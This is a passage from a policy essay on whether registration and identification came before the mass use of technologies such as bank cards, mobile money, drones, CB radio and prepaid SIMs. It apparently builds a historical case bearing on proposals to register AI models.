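The regulators seem to have thought that too strict a rule would put people off cards. Card companies warned them that customers disliked giving out social security numbers, especially over the telephone. The regulators agreed that requiring customers to do so "could alienate many potential customers" and let card issuers get the number from a credit reporting agency instead. They also gave way on several other points after banks complained about cost. The few commenters who estimated the extra work gave figures from 200 to 9,000 hours a year. In the final rule, the regulators dropped the requirement that banks keep copies of customers' documents.

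### Limits on losses

The $50 limit on losses may have mattered more to the public than customer identification, because people deciding whether to carry a card worry about a thief using it, and the limit dealt with that worry directly. The Bank Secrecy Act protected investigators' access to evidence. If it reassured customers at all, it did so indirectly, by making fraud harder.

The dates are consistent with this, since the share of families with a bank card more than doubled between 1970 and 1977. But growth didn't speed up right away. Brimmer (1972), a governor of the Federal Reserve, reported in *Trends and Developments in Credit Card Banking* that card lending had slowed after several years of vigorous growth. He attributed this to the recession of 1970–71 and to card plans maturing in some parts of the country. The ban on unsolicited cards, which was in the same statute as the $50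 limit, may also have slowed growth.

Limits on customers' losses do not seem to have been enough to make debit cards widely used. Congress limited these losses in 1978, but fewer than 10% of households had a debit card in 1992. A third used one by 1995 and close to half by 2001, as banks issued more cards and more shops could accept them.

A better comparison between countries concerns fraud rather than how many people used cards. In *Science* in 2006, Ross Anderson and Tyler Moore pointed out that when an American customer disputed a cash machine withdrawal, the bank had to refund the money or show that the customer was wrong. British banks could generally insist that their systems were secure and that the customer must be mistaken or lying. Yet British banks spent more on security and suffered more fraud. Anderson and Moore argued that they grew careless because they didn't have to pay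 for mistakes. Banks in both countries knew who their customers were, so the difference came from who bore the loss.

Limits on losses probably did more than customer identification for Americans' trust in cards. The evidence is mostly the public's reaction in 1999 and the fact that loss limits, unlike identification, addressed what cardholders feared. Nobody has compared otherwise similar places that had one measure without the other.

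### Mobile money in Kenya

Kenya is a better example for supporters of early identification. Safaricom, the country's largest mobile phone company, launched M-Pesa in March 2007. It lets people store money on their phones and send it by text message. To open an account, a customer took a national identity card or passport to an agent, typically a small shop, which recorded the details. Customers showed their ID again when they withdrew cash, and the agent wrote the transaction in a log book. Early customers couldn't hold more than 50,000 shillings (about $700 at the time) or send more than 35,000 at once, which limited how much money anyone could launder through one account.

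Safaricom identified its M-Pesa customers from the start, before mass use. The economists William Jack and Tavneet Suri surveyed the same Kenyan households in 2008 and again from late 2009, and found that the share with an M-Pesa user rose from 43% to 70%.

Legislation came later. The Central Bank of Kenya had allowed M-Pesa to launch by issuing a letter of no objection, and the identity checks were part of an arrangement between one company and its regulator. Kenya's anti-money-laundering act took effect only in 2010, around when the government began requiring people to register prepaid SIM cards, and Parliament passed a payment systems law in 2011.

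Checking customers' identity was easy because most Kenyan adults already had an identity card. The colonial government had introduced its forerunner, the *kipande*, around 1920 to control African workers. Men had to carry it, often in a metal case around the neck, and employers could use it to have workers arrested for leaving without permission. The *kipande* closely fits James Scott's account of legibility, in which states record people to make them easier to govern, though almost ninety years later its successor also helped a phone company identify its customers.

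Identification may have helped M-Pesa by satisfying the central bank, which could have stopped the service, but it is less likely to explain why customers wanted M-Pesa. Before M-Pesa, Kenyans working in the city often sent money home with a bus driver or a relative. Jack and Suri attribute the benefits they found to cheaper transfers. When a household that didn't use M-Pesa suffered a shock such as illness or job loss, its consumption fell by 7%, while M-Pesa users' consumption didn't fall, because they could get help from friends and family further away.

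Mobile money spread in Somalia without an identity system like Kenya's. In 2017, when the country had no functioning national identity card, a World Bank survey found that about 73% of people aged 16 and over used mobile money. The central bank didn't license the main provider until 2021. Mass use of mobile money therefore doesn't require official identification. The narrower claim about regulated adoption could still be true, because hardly anyone was regulating Somali mobile money at the time.

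### Aadhaar and Indian bank accounts

India deliberately built its identity system before its instant payment system. It issued the first Aadhaar number, a 12-digit number linked to fingerprints and iris scans, in September 2010. Three years later the Reserve Bank of India let banks use Aadhaar to check a new customer's identity electronically. In August 2014 the government began a campaign to get every household a bank account. UPI, a system for sending money instantly between bank accounts by phone, started in April 2016, the same month that the number of Aadhaar holders passed a billion.

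The World Bank's Global Findex survey found that 35% of Indian adults had an account in 2011, 53% in 2014 and 80% in 2017. UPI handled about 18 million payments in its first financial year and 131 billion in the year to March 2024. Of the payment systems covered here, India's is the clearest example of identification coming first, then accounts, then payments.

It is less clear how much of the growth Aadhaar caused. D'Silva and colleagues, in a 2019 paper for the Bank for International Settlements, calculated that India might have needed 47 years to reach 80% account ownership if it had relied on economic growth alone. They based this on the usual relationship between income and bank accounts in other countries, so the comparison includes the effect of everything unusual that India did, not just Aadhaar. The government was also pressing state-owned banks to open accounts without a minimum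 balance, and it wanted to pay welfare benefits into them. Aadhaar wasn't strictly necessary, because a person without documents could open a "small account" with a photograph and a signature, subject to limits on balances and withdrawals.

People can open an account without using it, just as they could receive a card in the post without using it. In 2017 nearly half of Indian account holders had made no deposit or withdrawal in the previous year.

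UPI also took off for other reasons. Mobile data became very cheap in late 2016, and that November the government abolished most banknotes overnight, leaving people short of cash. UPI doesn't need the payer's Aadhaar number, because it finds an account from a phone number or an address resembling an email address. In September 2018 the Supreme Court struck down the rule that made people link their bank accounts to Aadhaar. UPI payments rose from about 406 million that month to 955 million a year later. Evidently, growth could continue without compulsory linking, though by then banks had used Aadhaar to open a great many accounts.

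### Measuring the effect of identification

Supporters of Aadhaar often say that it cut the cost of checking a new customer from about $12 to six cents. A 2023 World Bank report for the G20 also gave six cents as the new cost but put the old one at 12 cents. Only the larger drop would explain why banks suddenly wanted poor customers, so it is hard to draw firm conclusions from either estimate.

In the best experiment, Xavier Giné, Jessica Goldberg and Dean Yang worked with a lender to paprika farmers in Malawi and randomly chose which groups of loan applicants had to give fingerprints. Malawi had no national identity card at the time, so a borrower who defaulted could apply again under another name. Among the fifth of farmers who looked least likely to repay, fingerprinting raised the repayment rate by about 40 percentage points. It made no difference to the others, who mostly repaid anyway.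 This is strong evidence that identification can change behaviour when people would otherwise escape their debts. The lender approved fingerprinted and other applicants at about the same rate, so the experiment doesn't show that identification helped more people get loans, although better repayment might lead a lender to expand later.

Identification requirements also exclude people. In the 2017 Findex survey, about 20% of adults without an account said they lacked the necessary documents, although about two-thirds said they had too little money. South Africa relaxed its rules in 2004 so that banks could open basic accounts without proof of address, which many people in informal settlements didn't have. Banks opened about six million of these accounts in four years. Low fees and advertising must have contributed to this growth, but requiring less identification didn't prevent it.

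In a randomised trial in the Indian state of Jharkhand, Karthik Muralidharan, Paul Niehaus and Sandip Sukhtankar found that requiring people to prove their identity with Aadhaar to collect subsidised food brought no measurable benefit by itself. People who hadn't previously linked an Aadhaar number to their ration card received about 10% less. Although the trial covered food rations rather than bank accounts, it suggests that adding an identity check to a service people already use can leave some of them worse off.

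### PayPal and Bitcoin

Online payments in the United States began with identification by private companies. PayPal launched in 1999 and required little more than an email address and a card or bank account. To check that a bank account belonged to the user, it deposited two amounts of a few cents each and asked the user to report them. A Treasury rule gave money transfer businesses until the end of 2001 to register. PayPal had 12.8 million accounts by then, and several states were still asking whether it needed a licence.

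Bitcoin started in January 2009 with even less customer identification. A Bitcoin address is an identifier in the private sense, because the network uses it to track where coins move. But people can create an address without giving a name, so no record links it to a responsible person.

On 18 March 2013 the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network published guidance on virtual currencies. It classed businesses that exchanged them for dollars, or for each other, as money transmitters, so they had to register, keep records and run a programme against money laundering. People who only used Bitcoin to buy things did not. The guidance interpreted existing rules rather than creating new ones, but many exchanges had not known that the rules covered them, and people had already been trading bitcoins for about three years.

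People were using Bitcoin before exchanges had to register, but mass use of cryptocurrency came afterwards. In 2015, 1% of Americans told the Pew Research Center that they had ever used, collected or traded Bitcoin, and by 2021, 16% said they had used or traded some cryptocurrency. Regulators approved the first American funds that hold Bitcoin directly in January 2024, almost eleven years after the guidance. A supporter of early registration could fairly count this as a case where registration came before a contested use. Rising prices are a more obvious reason for the growth, but registration may also have contributed, because exchanges needed bank accounts and a bank was unlikely to open one for an unregistered exchange.

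Registering exchanges let investigators trace Bitcoin payments to people without a register of every user. Every Bitcoin payment is public, so anyone can follow coins from one address to the next, and the trail often ends at an exchange where someone wants to convert them to ordinary money. In 2013, Sarah Meiklejohn and colleagues worked out which addresses belonged to which business by making 344 transactions with exchanges and other services. An exchange that had identified its customers could then supply the name of the person involved.

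Registration and identification did little for customers who worried about losing their money. FTX's American exchange was registered with the Treasury when the FTX group collapsed in November 2022. The group's main exchange, based in the Bahamas, owed customers about $8 billion that it didn't have. FTX had asked those customers for identification too, but no law required it to insure their deposits.

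## Drones: registration, pilot certificates and Remote ID

Americans had probably bought more than a million drones before the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) made hobbyists register them, so registration came too late to explain why the hobby caught on. But the FAA has allowed riskier flights, such as those for business, over people or out of the pilot's sight, in stages, and has required operators to register or identify themselves at each stage. Identification could therefore have helped to bring about these later permissions.

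### Hobbyists fly first

Hobbyists flew radio-controlled model planes for decades without a government register. The FAA published voluntary safety guidelines in 1981, according to Kavanaugh's (2017) appeals court opinion in *John Taylor v. Michael Huerta*. In 2007 the agency announced that commercial operators of unmanned aircraft had to follow its rules, but it did not extend this requirement to hobbyists.

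Congress put this distinction into law in 2012. The FAA could not make any rules about model aircraft flown for fun, within sight and under a hobby organisation's guidelines, but it could still act against people who endangered other aircraft. Congress also ordered the agency to write general rules for commercial drones. In the meantime, the agency could decide that some drones were already safe enough to fly (Garland, 2018, *John A. Taylor v. Federal Aviation Administration*).

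The FAA granted the first of these exemptions in September 2014, to six film and television companies, and had granted more than 5,000 by August 2016. Operators had to register each drone through the paper system for ordinary aircraft, and their pilots needed a licence to fly manned aircraft. So registration came before lawful commercial use, as did a pilot test that had little to do with drones. Some operators flew without permission. In October 2015 the FAA proposed a $1.9 million penalty against SkyPan, an aerial photography company, for unauthorised flights. SkyPan later settled for $200,000.

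Hobby drones became popular around the same time. In 2013 the Chinese company DJI began selling the Phantom, which a beginner could fly out of the box. The FAA's *Registration and Marking Requirements for Small Unmanned Aircraft* (2015) estimated that hobbyists flew 200,000 drones in 2014 and would buy 1.6 million in 2015, half of them in the last three months of the year.

That was only about one drone for every 80 American households. *Transforming Aviation* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, cites 1.87 million recreational drones in 2025, or about one for every 70 households. A hobby with more than a million machines is no longer at an early stage, though someone could argue that registration came first because drones have never reached mass use by the household measures used for cars. Those measures suit drones less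 well, since few people expect every family to own one.

### A register in nine weeks

On 19 October 2015 the Transportation Secretary, Anthony Foxx, announced that owners would have to register their drones, and gave a task force until 20 November to recommend how. The register opened on 21 December, just before many Americans received drones for Christmas. The drone industry's lobbying group wanted registration to cover hobbyists as well as businesses, according to Popular Science's *The Government Wants To Register Drones*, while the model aircraft hobbyists' association was more cautious.

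An owner aged 13 or over registered on a website by giving a name, postal address and email address and paying $5, then put the resulting number on any drone that weighed more than 0.55 pounds (250 grams). Registering didn't require a test, and one registration covered all of a hobbyist's drones. Commercial operators, who could use the website from March 2016, paid for each drone separately.

The FAA wanted to trace drones to their owners after accidents and to teach the rules to new owners who knew nothing about aviation. It skipped the usual round of public comments because reports of potentially unsafe flights were rising quickly, from 238 in all of 2014 to 1,133 in the first eleven months of 2015.

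The FAA described seven incidents from 2015, but registration numbers on the drones would have made little difference in most of them. In four cases, including a drone that crashed at the White House and one whose debris injured a baby in Pasadena, the authorities found the pilot without a register. In two others, drones kept firefighting aircraft away from wildfires in California, and nobody in those aircraft could have read a number on a drone. Until 2019, owners could even put the number inside the battery compartment. A number might have helped in the seventh case, in which a drone brought down a power line in West Hollywood.

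Owners registered quickly at first. Ablon, Crocker and colleagues report 181,000 registrations by 6 January 2016 in *Robust and Scalable UAS Registration*, a white paper from a drone software company that supported the register. That was already more than half the number of manned civil aircraft on the American register. By January 2018 the drone register had a million entries, with 878,000 for hobbyists and 122,000 for individual drones that belonged mostly to businesses and public bodies.

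A compliance rate is hard to calculate from these figures, because the register leaves out people who didn't register and a hobbyist can own several drones. In 2015 the FAA expected hobbyists to buy 3.5 million drones over two years, or about four for every hobbyist who had registered by January 2018. Some of those drones must have broken, stayed indoors or weighed too little to need registration, and the forecast may have been too high. Even so, many owners probably never registered.

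### Costs and benefits

The best-known objection to registration came before the register opened. *Clarification of the Applicability of Aircraft Registration Requirements for Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, a comment that the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, sent to the government in 2015, predicted "large costs relative to trivial benefits". It argued that any weight limit low enough to include the drone that crashed at the White House, which weighed under 3 pounds, would also include millions of toys. It added that people could build drones from parts, resell them or buy them from foreign websites, and that someone planning to break the law could choose not to register.

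The Mercatus Center also pointed to Canada's firearms register. The government estimated in 1995 that it would cost $119 million, but it ended up costing between $629 million and $2 billion, for fewer than 8 million guns. Canada later scrapped most of the register.

The FAA's cost estimates don't really answer this objection. The agency expected its web register to cost the government and owners $56 million by 2020 and to produce a net saving of $327 million. But the saving came from sparing commercial operators the paper register, and the FAA didn't put a value on the accidents it hoped to prevent. It expected commercial sales to reach nearly 11 million drones by 2020, but the whole commercial fleet was only about 727,000 at the end of 2022, according to GAO's *Drones* (2024). The real saving was therefore probably much smaller.

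The Mercatus Center's comparison with guns looks weak in hindsight, because a web form with a $5 fee handled a million entries in about two years. The comment also recommended Canada's approach to drones, which didn't require hobbyists to register at the time, but Canada introduced registration and pilot certificates for drones of 250 grams or more in June 2019. The comment's doubts about the safety benefits of registration have held up better.

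Patrick Egan, a drone journalist, made a related complaint in *The Registration Task Force Debacle, A Retrospective* (sUAS News, 2018). The FAA's head, Michael Huerta, had promised that registered owners who didn't fly safely would "know there will be consequences". Egan wrote that the FAA had used the register to impose few consequences, if any. He said that Best Buy and Walmart, which both had seats on the task force, had blocked a plan to register drones at the point of sale. He thought a one-line notice of the rules, signed by the buyer in the shop, would have been a powerful enforcement tool.

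Hadfield's argument depends on gatekeepers checking the register, so Egan's point about shops matters, though Egan gives little data. A shop that sold drones only to people who had registered would have been an obvious gatekeeper, but the FAA relied on owners to register themselves after buying them.

### Pilot certificates and a court case

In June 2016 the FAA published Part 107, its general rule for small commercial drones, which took effect that August. Operators no longer needed individual exemptions for ordinary flights. Pilots had to pass a written test on subjects such as airspace and weather, but they didn't need a manned aircraft licence or a flying test. They had to keep the drone in sight and fly only in daylight or, with proper lights, at twilight.

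The register can't have been the main reason for Part 107, because Congress had ordered a commercial rule in 2012 and the FAA had proposed one in February 2015, eight months before Foxx announced the register. The web form made the rule easier to run, since the FAA estimated that registering all small drones on paper would cost more than $775 million over five years. Part 107 also replaced a demanding licence with an easier one, so commercial flying became more open as registration spread.

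The hobbyists' register was soon challenged on the legal grounds that the Mercatus Center had predicted. Congress had told the FAA in 2012 not to make any rule about model aircraft. John Taylor, a hobbyist in Washington, D.C., sued, and in May 2017 the appeals court struck down registration for model aircraft because it broke that ban. "Statutory interpretation does not get much simpler," Judge Kavanaugh wrote. He accepted that registration might well improve safety to some degree but left that question to Congress.

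The FAA offered to refund hobbyists' $5 registration fee. Congress restored the register in a defence bill in December 2017, after almost seven months in which hobbyists had no duty to register. That gap is weak evidence about whether the register worked, because most active owners already had a registration number and the period was too short to separate the effect of the ruling from the usual rise in flying each summer. Taylor lost a second case, against Part 107, in July 2018.

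In 2018, Congress repealed its 2012 ban on hobby rules and told the FAA to create a safety test for hobbyists. The FAA introduced it in June 2021 as a free online test that lets people correct their wrong answers. American hobbyists had to register more than five years before they had to take a test, though both requirements came much sooner than they did for British drivers.

### How Remote ID works

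A number on a drone is useful only to someone who has the drone. Remote ID, which the FAA calls a "digital license plate", lets people read the number while the drone is in the air. The FAA published the rule in January 2021, and pilots can comply in three ways:

1. They can fly a drone with Remote ID built in. It continuously broadcasts an identifier (normally its serial number), its position, altitude and speed, the time, and the position of the pilot's controller.
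2. They can attach a separate module to an older drone. This broadcasts the place where the drone took off instead of the pilot's position.
3. They can fly without Remote ID at a site approved by the FAA, such as a model aircraft club's field.

The broadcast uses Wi-Fi or Bluetooth, so anyone nearby with a suitable phone or receiver can pick it up. It doesn't include the owner's name but, unlike a car's number plate, it shows where the pilot is. A police officer at a stadium might see a serial number and the pilot's position on a map, and could walk over without knowing who the pilot is. A drone-racing retailer argued in court that broadcasting the pilot's position was an unconstitutional search, but lost in 2022.

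If the pilot has gone, the officer needs the FAA's register, which isn't open to the public. In early 2024 the police had to ask one of 25 FAA agents across the country, who also worked on cases such as drug smuggling by air. The agents typically replied within 48 hours. All seven law enforcement agencies that GAO asked about this said the wait would significantly delay their response. Local police forces also knew little about Remote ID. Drones therefore had identification and registration well before police could trace them quickly.

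Access has improved since then. By January 2026 the FAA had built a system that lets authorised users look up a drone's registration, according to the updates published with GAO's *Drones* (2024). The Department of Homeland Security can use it, but the Department of Justice chose not to take part. The FAA demonstrated an app for local police at a conference in March. Homeland Security had promised a police app of its own by August 2025, but GAO was still waiting for an update on it in January 2026. The department had also warned that the full benefits would require an extensive network of sensors to pick up the broadcasts.

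The FAA also delayed enforcement. Manufacturers had to build Remote ID into new drones from September 2022, but the FAA held off enforcing this for three months. Pilots had to use Remote ID from September 2023, but the FAA held off for six months, admitting that many might find it "difficult or impossible" to comply in time.

### Sightings and penalties

Reports of unsafe drone flights kept increasing after registration began. The FAA received 238 in 2014 and roughly 2,000 in 2017, and in recent years it has said it gets more than 100 a month near airports alone. There were also many more drones by then, so flying may have become safer per drone. The reports are poor evidence either way, because a pilot who glimpses something small at high speed can easily mistake a bird or a balloon for a drone. The model aircraft association examined 764 of the early reports and found that only 27 described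 a near miss.

Penalties have been rare. The FAA announced in August 2024 that it had proposed fines totalling $341,413 against 27 people between October 2022 and June 2024. If it received 100 reports a month over that time, it proposed about one fine for every 75 reports. Most of these cases date from before the FAA began to enforce Remote ID, which may raise the rate of fines once more police forces can use it. So far there is little evidence that either the register or Remote ID has made American drone flights safer.

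### Europe and Britain

From 30 November 2019, Britain required owners of drones weighing 250 grams or more to register, and the people who flew them to pass an online test. The European Union's common rules, which took effect on 31 December 2020, require registration for drones of 250 grams or more and for most lighter ones with a camera. Pilots of all but the lightest drones must pass at least an online test. Both registers list the operator, who puts one number on all their drones, much as American hobbyists do.

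These registers came after people had taken up the hobby, as in the United States. In December 2018, almost a year before Britain's register opened, reported drone sightings shut Gatwick Airport for more than a day and disrupted the journeys of about 140,000 passengers. The police never found out who was responsible. A register probably would not have helped, because nobody recovered a drone or read a number. Britain began to phase in Remote ID in January 2026, when the EU already required it for many drones.

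Britain and the EU introduced registration and testing together, whereas American hobbyists had to register years before they had to take a test. That gap came partly from a 2012 law that protected hobbyists from new rules, so it doesn't show that registration naturally comes first.

### Flights over people

The strongest evidence that identification made riskier drone use possible comes from flights over people. The FAA had planned to propose a rule for these flights around the end of 2016, but federal security agencies worried that police couldn't tell an innocent drone over a crowd from a hostile one. When the FAA proposed the rule in February 2019, it said it would settle its policy on Remote ID before allowing the flights. It published the final rules on Remote ID and on flights over people on the same day in January 2021. The rule on flights over people amended Part 107 to let pilots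 fly at night, and in some circumstances over people, without a waiver, according to Knobbe Martens' *Proposed FAA Rule to Allow Drone Operations Beyond Visual Line of Sight*.

With drones, the people withholding permission said what they wanted, and the FAA gave permission once it had provided for those demands. This is stronger evidence of causation than anything in the history of aircraft registration, and about as strong as the Automobile Club's bargain over British number plates.

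Pilots could fly at night and over people from April 2021, more than two years before they had to use Remote ID, although sustained flights over open-air crowds required it from the start. The FAA had already approved thousands of night flights individually before April 2021. The rules also set safety conditions. Drones that flew over people couldn't have exposed blades that might cut skin, and heavier ones had to meet limits on how badly they could injure someone. Night flights required extra training and a flashing light.

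| | Hobby flights in the US | Commercial flights in the US |
|---|---|---|
| First compulsory registration | December 2015 (suspended May to December 2017) | 2014, as a condition of exemptions |
| First test designed for drone pilots | 2021 | 2016 |
| Compulsory Remote ID | September 2023 (enforced from March 2024) | September 2023 (enforced from March 2024) |
| Compulsory insurance under federal law | None | None |
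| Wide use | More than a million drones sold by the end of 2015 | About 727,000 drones by the end of 2022 |
| General permission to fly over people | – | 2021, with conditions |
| General permission to fly out of sight | – | Not by 3 December 2026 |

### Flights out of sight

A drone that delivers parcels or inspects a long pipeline has to fly beyond its operator's sight. American operators still need individual permission to do this. The FAA had approved more than 1,000 waivers by December 2025, according to GAO, most of them for drones that avoid other aircraft by detecting the position signals those aircraft broadcast. AOPA's *Proposed drone rule seeks right-of-way changes* reports that the delivery company Zipline passed a million deliveries on four continents by April 2024, some of them under FAA waivers.

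On 7 August 2025 the FAA proposed a general rule, known as Part 108. An executive order required a final version by April 2026, according to DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025). The FAA missed that date. Congress had set a separate deadline of 7 December 2026. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reports that on 3 December the final rule was still under review at the White House, where it had been since 10 July.

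Remote ID is a small part of the proposal. The FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* explains that operators would need FAA approval for the area where they fly, along with a permit for lower-risk flights or a certificate for higher-risk ones. Manufacturers would have to test their drones against industry standards. The drones would have to detect and avoid other aircraft automatically, and key staff would go through security checks. The two people responsible for an operation under a certificate wouldn't need a pilot certificate, so the FAA would focus less on the individual pilot and more on the company and the drone.

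The hardest questions have been about collisions. The proposal would sometimes require a manned aircraft that doesn't broadcast its position to give way to a drone, and the FAA reopened public comments on this provision in early 2026. Remote ID does little to prevent collisions, because its signal has a short range and isn't always reliable. Commercial drone companies told GAO that they needed live data over a network instead. The FAA had proposed network-based Remote ID in 2019 but dropped it after practical difficulties and cybersecurity objections.

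Remote ID will therefore have come before general permission to fly out of sight, but the FAA still hasn't granted that permission almost six years after publishing the Remote ID rule. Identification may have been necessary to satisfy the security agencies, as it was for flights over people, but it clearly wasn't enough for pilots of small planes and helicopters, who want to know that a drone will get out of their way.

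## Technologies that spread without registration and technologies licensed before use

People arguing for registration usually cite cars, aircraft, bank accounts and drones, all of which ended up with registers. Some technologies spread just as widely without one, and governments refused to allow a few others until someone had shown that they were safe. The bicycle is the closest comparison to the car, because it used the same roads and a cyclist who hit someone could also ride away.

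### Bicycles on the same roads

In the 1880s many American towns and parks kept cyclists out, partly because bicycles frightened horses. A New York law of 1887, which cyclists called the Liberty Bill, stopped local authorities from closing a road or park drive to bicycles if it was open to other pleasure carriages. Parliament did much the same for England and Wales in 1888 by declaring bicycles to be carriages and cancelling local rules against them. Neither law required anyone to register, though Parliament's required cyclists to carry a lamp at night and give a warning when overtaking.

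The law had accepted the bicycle, on stated conditions, before the boom of the 1890s, when American factories at their peak made more than a million a year. The bicycle shows that the law can accept a machine without requiring identification, even if its user can leave the scene of an accident.

New York's legislature overruled local bans on bicycles in 1887 and on cars in 1901, but only motorists had to put their initials on their vehicles. The judge who upheld the state's number plates in 1904 pointed to the weight and speed of cars, a reason that doesn't apply to bicycles. Cyclists rarely kill other people. In Great Britain, collisions with bicycles kill about three pedestrians a year, while motor vehicles kill several hundred.

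Ordinary law served in place of a register, though not very well. An English court decided in 1879 that a cyclist could be guilty of furious driving, an offence Parliament had created with carriages in mind. An injured pedestrian could also sue for negligence, but both remedies depended on somebody catching the rider.

Many towns licensed bicycles later, mostly to recover stolen ones or raise a little money. Toronto began in 1935 and stopped in 1957, partly because the scheme was turning children into lawbreakers and harming their relations with the police. Los Angeles dropped its licence in 2009 after cyclists complained that the police enforced it selectively. Switzerland made cyclists buy a sticker that included liability insurance, but abolished the requirement from 2012 because most people already had a policy that covered cycling.

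Japan has required owners to register their bicycles since 1994, decades after cycling became common there. Owners usually register through the shop that sells them the bicycle. There is no penalty for not registering, but registration helps the police return stolen bicycles.

### Internet users and their providers

On the early internet, anyone who wanted a domain name, the memorable part of a web address, had to register it with a name and contact details. Nobody checked these details very carefully. The GAO estimated in 2005 that about 5% of domain names in the largest domains had obviously false information in at least one required field. People who only read websites, sent email or posted on somebody else's site weren't in these records. The share of American adults who used the internet rose from 14% in 1995 to about half in 2000.

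Most home users had a contract with an internet provider, which knew who paid the bill and could often tell which customer was using a network address at a given time. Between 2003 and 2008, American record companies relied on this to pursue more than 30,000 people for sharing music. They often sued unnamed defendants and asked the court to make the provider identify them. The companies could therefore trace people through a private contract and a court order, without a public register. This could lead them to the wrong person, since the customer who paid for a connection wasn't necessarily the one who had used it.

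South Korea tried to add identification after most of its people were online. From 2007, a law required large websites to verify users' identities before letting them post. The communications regulator found that the share of malicious comments fell by less than one percentage point in the following year, although a 2011 study by Daegon Cho found a significant fall in abusive behaviour overall. Also in 2011, hackers stole the details of about 35 million users of two popular South Korean sites. The Constitutional Court struck down the law in 2012.

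The South Korean evidence is mixed on whether identification improved behaviour, but it plainly wasn't what got people to use the internet.

### Wi-Fi and the approved device

Wi-Fi had the government's permission from the start. The FCC, the American radio regulator, had allowed a few kinds of unlicensed device since the late 1930s, but only for narrow purposes (Marcus Spectrum Solutions, *Where Did Wi-Fi and Bluetooth Come From?*, 2010). In May 1985 the FCC opened three radio bands to almost any unlicensed use, as long as devices stayed within limits on power and interference.

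The telecommunications industry overwhelmingly opposed the change. Lucasfilm, the maker of Star Wars, was one of the few supporters, because it had trouble transmitting the voice of the robot C-3PO. The Regulatory Review's *The Regulatory Triumph of Wi-Fi* (2023) summarises the legal scholar John Blevins's argument that the policy succeeded because its rules were simple. The FCC set a general power limit instead of deciding case by case which devices to allow. Garage door openers and remote controls soon flourished, and Wi-Fi followed in the late 1990s.

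Makers must still get radio equipment authorised before importing or marketing it, according to the FCC's *Approval Guide*. A code on a Wi-Fi router identifies its maker and model, but the FCC doesn't record who bought it. So the FCC requires the device to be certified instead of the user being registered. This suits Wi-Fi because the main danger is interference, which depends largely on how the device is built.

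Certification can also obstruct a new product. Michael Marcus, the engineer behind the 1985 rules, writes in Marcus Spectrum Solutions' *Early Civil Spread Spectrum History* that the FCC added a technical requirement in 1990 after manufacturers complained about rivals' badly designed products. People later questioned whether a new version of Wi-Fi met the requirement. Marcus, who had opposed it, says it nearly kept Wi-Fi off the market before the FCC decided not to pursue the issue.

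Something like registration has since appeared for one kind of Wi-Fi. In 2020 the FCC opened another band, at 6 gigahertz, that was already used by licensed services such as microwave links. Low-power indoor devices can use it freely. Wireless Innovation Forum's *AFC FAQ* explains that more powerful devices must report their location and serial number to an automated system, and can transmit only on the frequencies and at the power levels it lists as available. Wi-Fi had been in mass use for years by then, but registration came before these more powerful devices could share the band, and it covers only devices that could interfere with other users.

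### The Citizens Band licence

Citizens Band (CB) is a short-range radio service that lets ordinary people talk from cars, trucks and homes. The FCC started it in its present form in 1958 and required a licence from the beginning. Applicants didn't have to pass a test or show that they needed a radio, so the licence worked much like registration. The FCC could revoke it, though, and operators had to give their call signs on the air.

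The system more or less worked for about 15 years. After the oil embargo of 1973–74, the United States adopted a 55 mph speed limit, and truck drivers began using CB to warn each other about speed traps. The number of licences rose from 1.1 million to 1.5 million in the first half of 1975, according to GAO's *Actions Taken or Needed To Curb Widespread Abuse of the Citizens Band* (1975). By 1976, about 600,000 applications were arriving every month, according to FCC commissioner James Quello's *C B Radio* (1976).

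Many people didn't apply for a licence. When the FCC inspected trucks with CB radios, it found that nearly 57% of the operators had no licence. Others applied but got tired of waiting, and Quello admitted that long delays had often led people to transmit illegally. Because of these delays, the FCC began letting buyers use their radios as soon as they had posted the form.

A licence didn't make a user easy to trace. Many operators used names like Silver Fox or Mule Skinner instead of their call signs, which was the violation the FCC cited most often in 1974. Its engineers drove around with direction-finding equipment and could take an hour to locate one offender. The FCC considered requiring every radio to identify itself automatically, much as drones do now. But it would also have had to record who owned each radio and update the record after every resale, and it would have taken six to eight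 years for most radios in use to have the feature.

The penalties also gave people a reason not to register. The FCC could fine a licensed operator for breaking the rules, but it usually sent an unlicensed one a warning letter because its only stronger option was criminal prosecution. In 1978, Congress granted the FCC's request for the power to fine both.

The CB radio service had about 14 million licensees at its peak in 1979, and between 20 million and 30 million radios. By 1983 licensees had fallen to between 5 million and 8 million, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *CB radio*. The U.S. Congress's *Communications Amendments Act of 1982* allowed the FCC to stop requiring individual licences, and the FCC did so from mid-June 1983. It expected to save more than $360,000 a year and conceded that the licence had been of little value compared with its cost. The power limits and other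 operating rules stayed in force.

The CB licence came about 17 years before mass use, but that timing doesn't show that early registration succeeded. The licence doesn't explain the boom, which happened while users were ignoring it in large numbers. It probably doesn't explain the decline either. The Monitor blamed overcrowded channels and fading novelty. Violations had already fallen as casual users lost interest, so it would be hard to tell from the years after 1983 whether the licence had ever improved behaviour.

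### Registering prepaid phones

Prepaid phones became popular partly because customers could pay in cash, without a contract or a credit check. In many countries, customers could also stay anonymous until the government required identification, usually after mobile phones were already common. By 2016, about 90 countries required buyers of prepaid SIM cards to identify themselves, according to GSMA's *Mandatory ‘real name’ registration by prepaid SIM card users*. Privacy International's *Timeline of SIM Card Registration Laws* counts 157 governments with some form of this requirement by early 2021.

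SIM registration is much easier to enforce than a CB licence, because a phone company can disconnect a card. In 2015 Nigeria's regulator fined the phone company MTN $5.2 billion, later reduced by about two-thirds, for failing to cut off 5.1 million improperly registered cards. In April 2022 the government blocked outgoing calls from more than 70 million lines that their owners hadn't linked to a national identity number. The ability to cut off service is the "off-switch" that Hadfield wants for AI models, and it works in the sense that people lose their service.

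Governments mostly justify these laws as a way to fight crime and terrorism, but the evidence for this is poor. GSMA's *Mandatory registration of prepaid SIM cards* (2016) found no empirical evidence that registration directly reduced crime. The GSMA represents mobile operators, which have to carry out the checks, so it has a reason to be sceptical. But *Missed Connections*, a law journal article, also found that governments had offered little beyond anecdotes to support their claims, and noted that some case studies contradicted those claims. The European Commission asked member states in 2012 for evidence of benefits and concluded that a common EU rule would help neither criminal investigations nor the single market.

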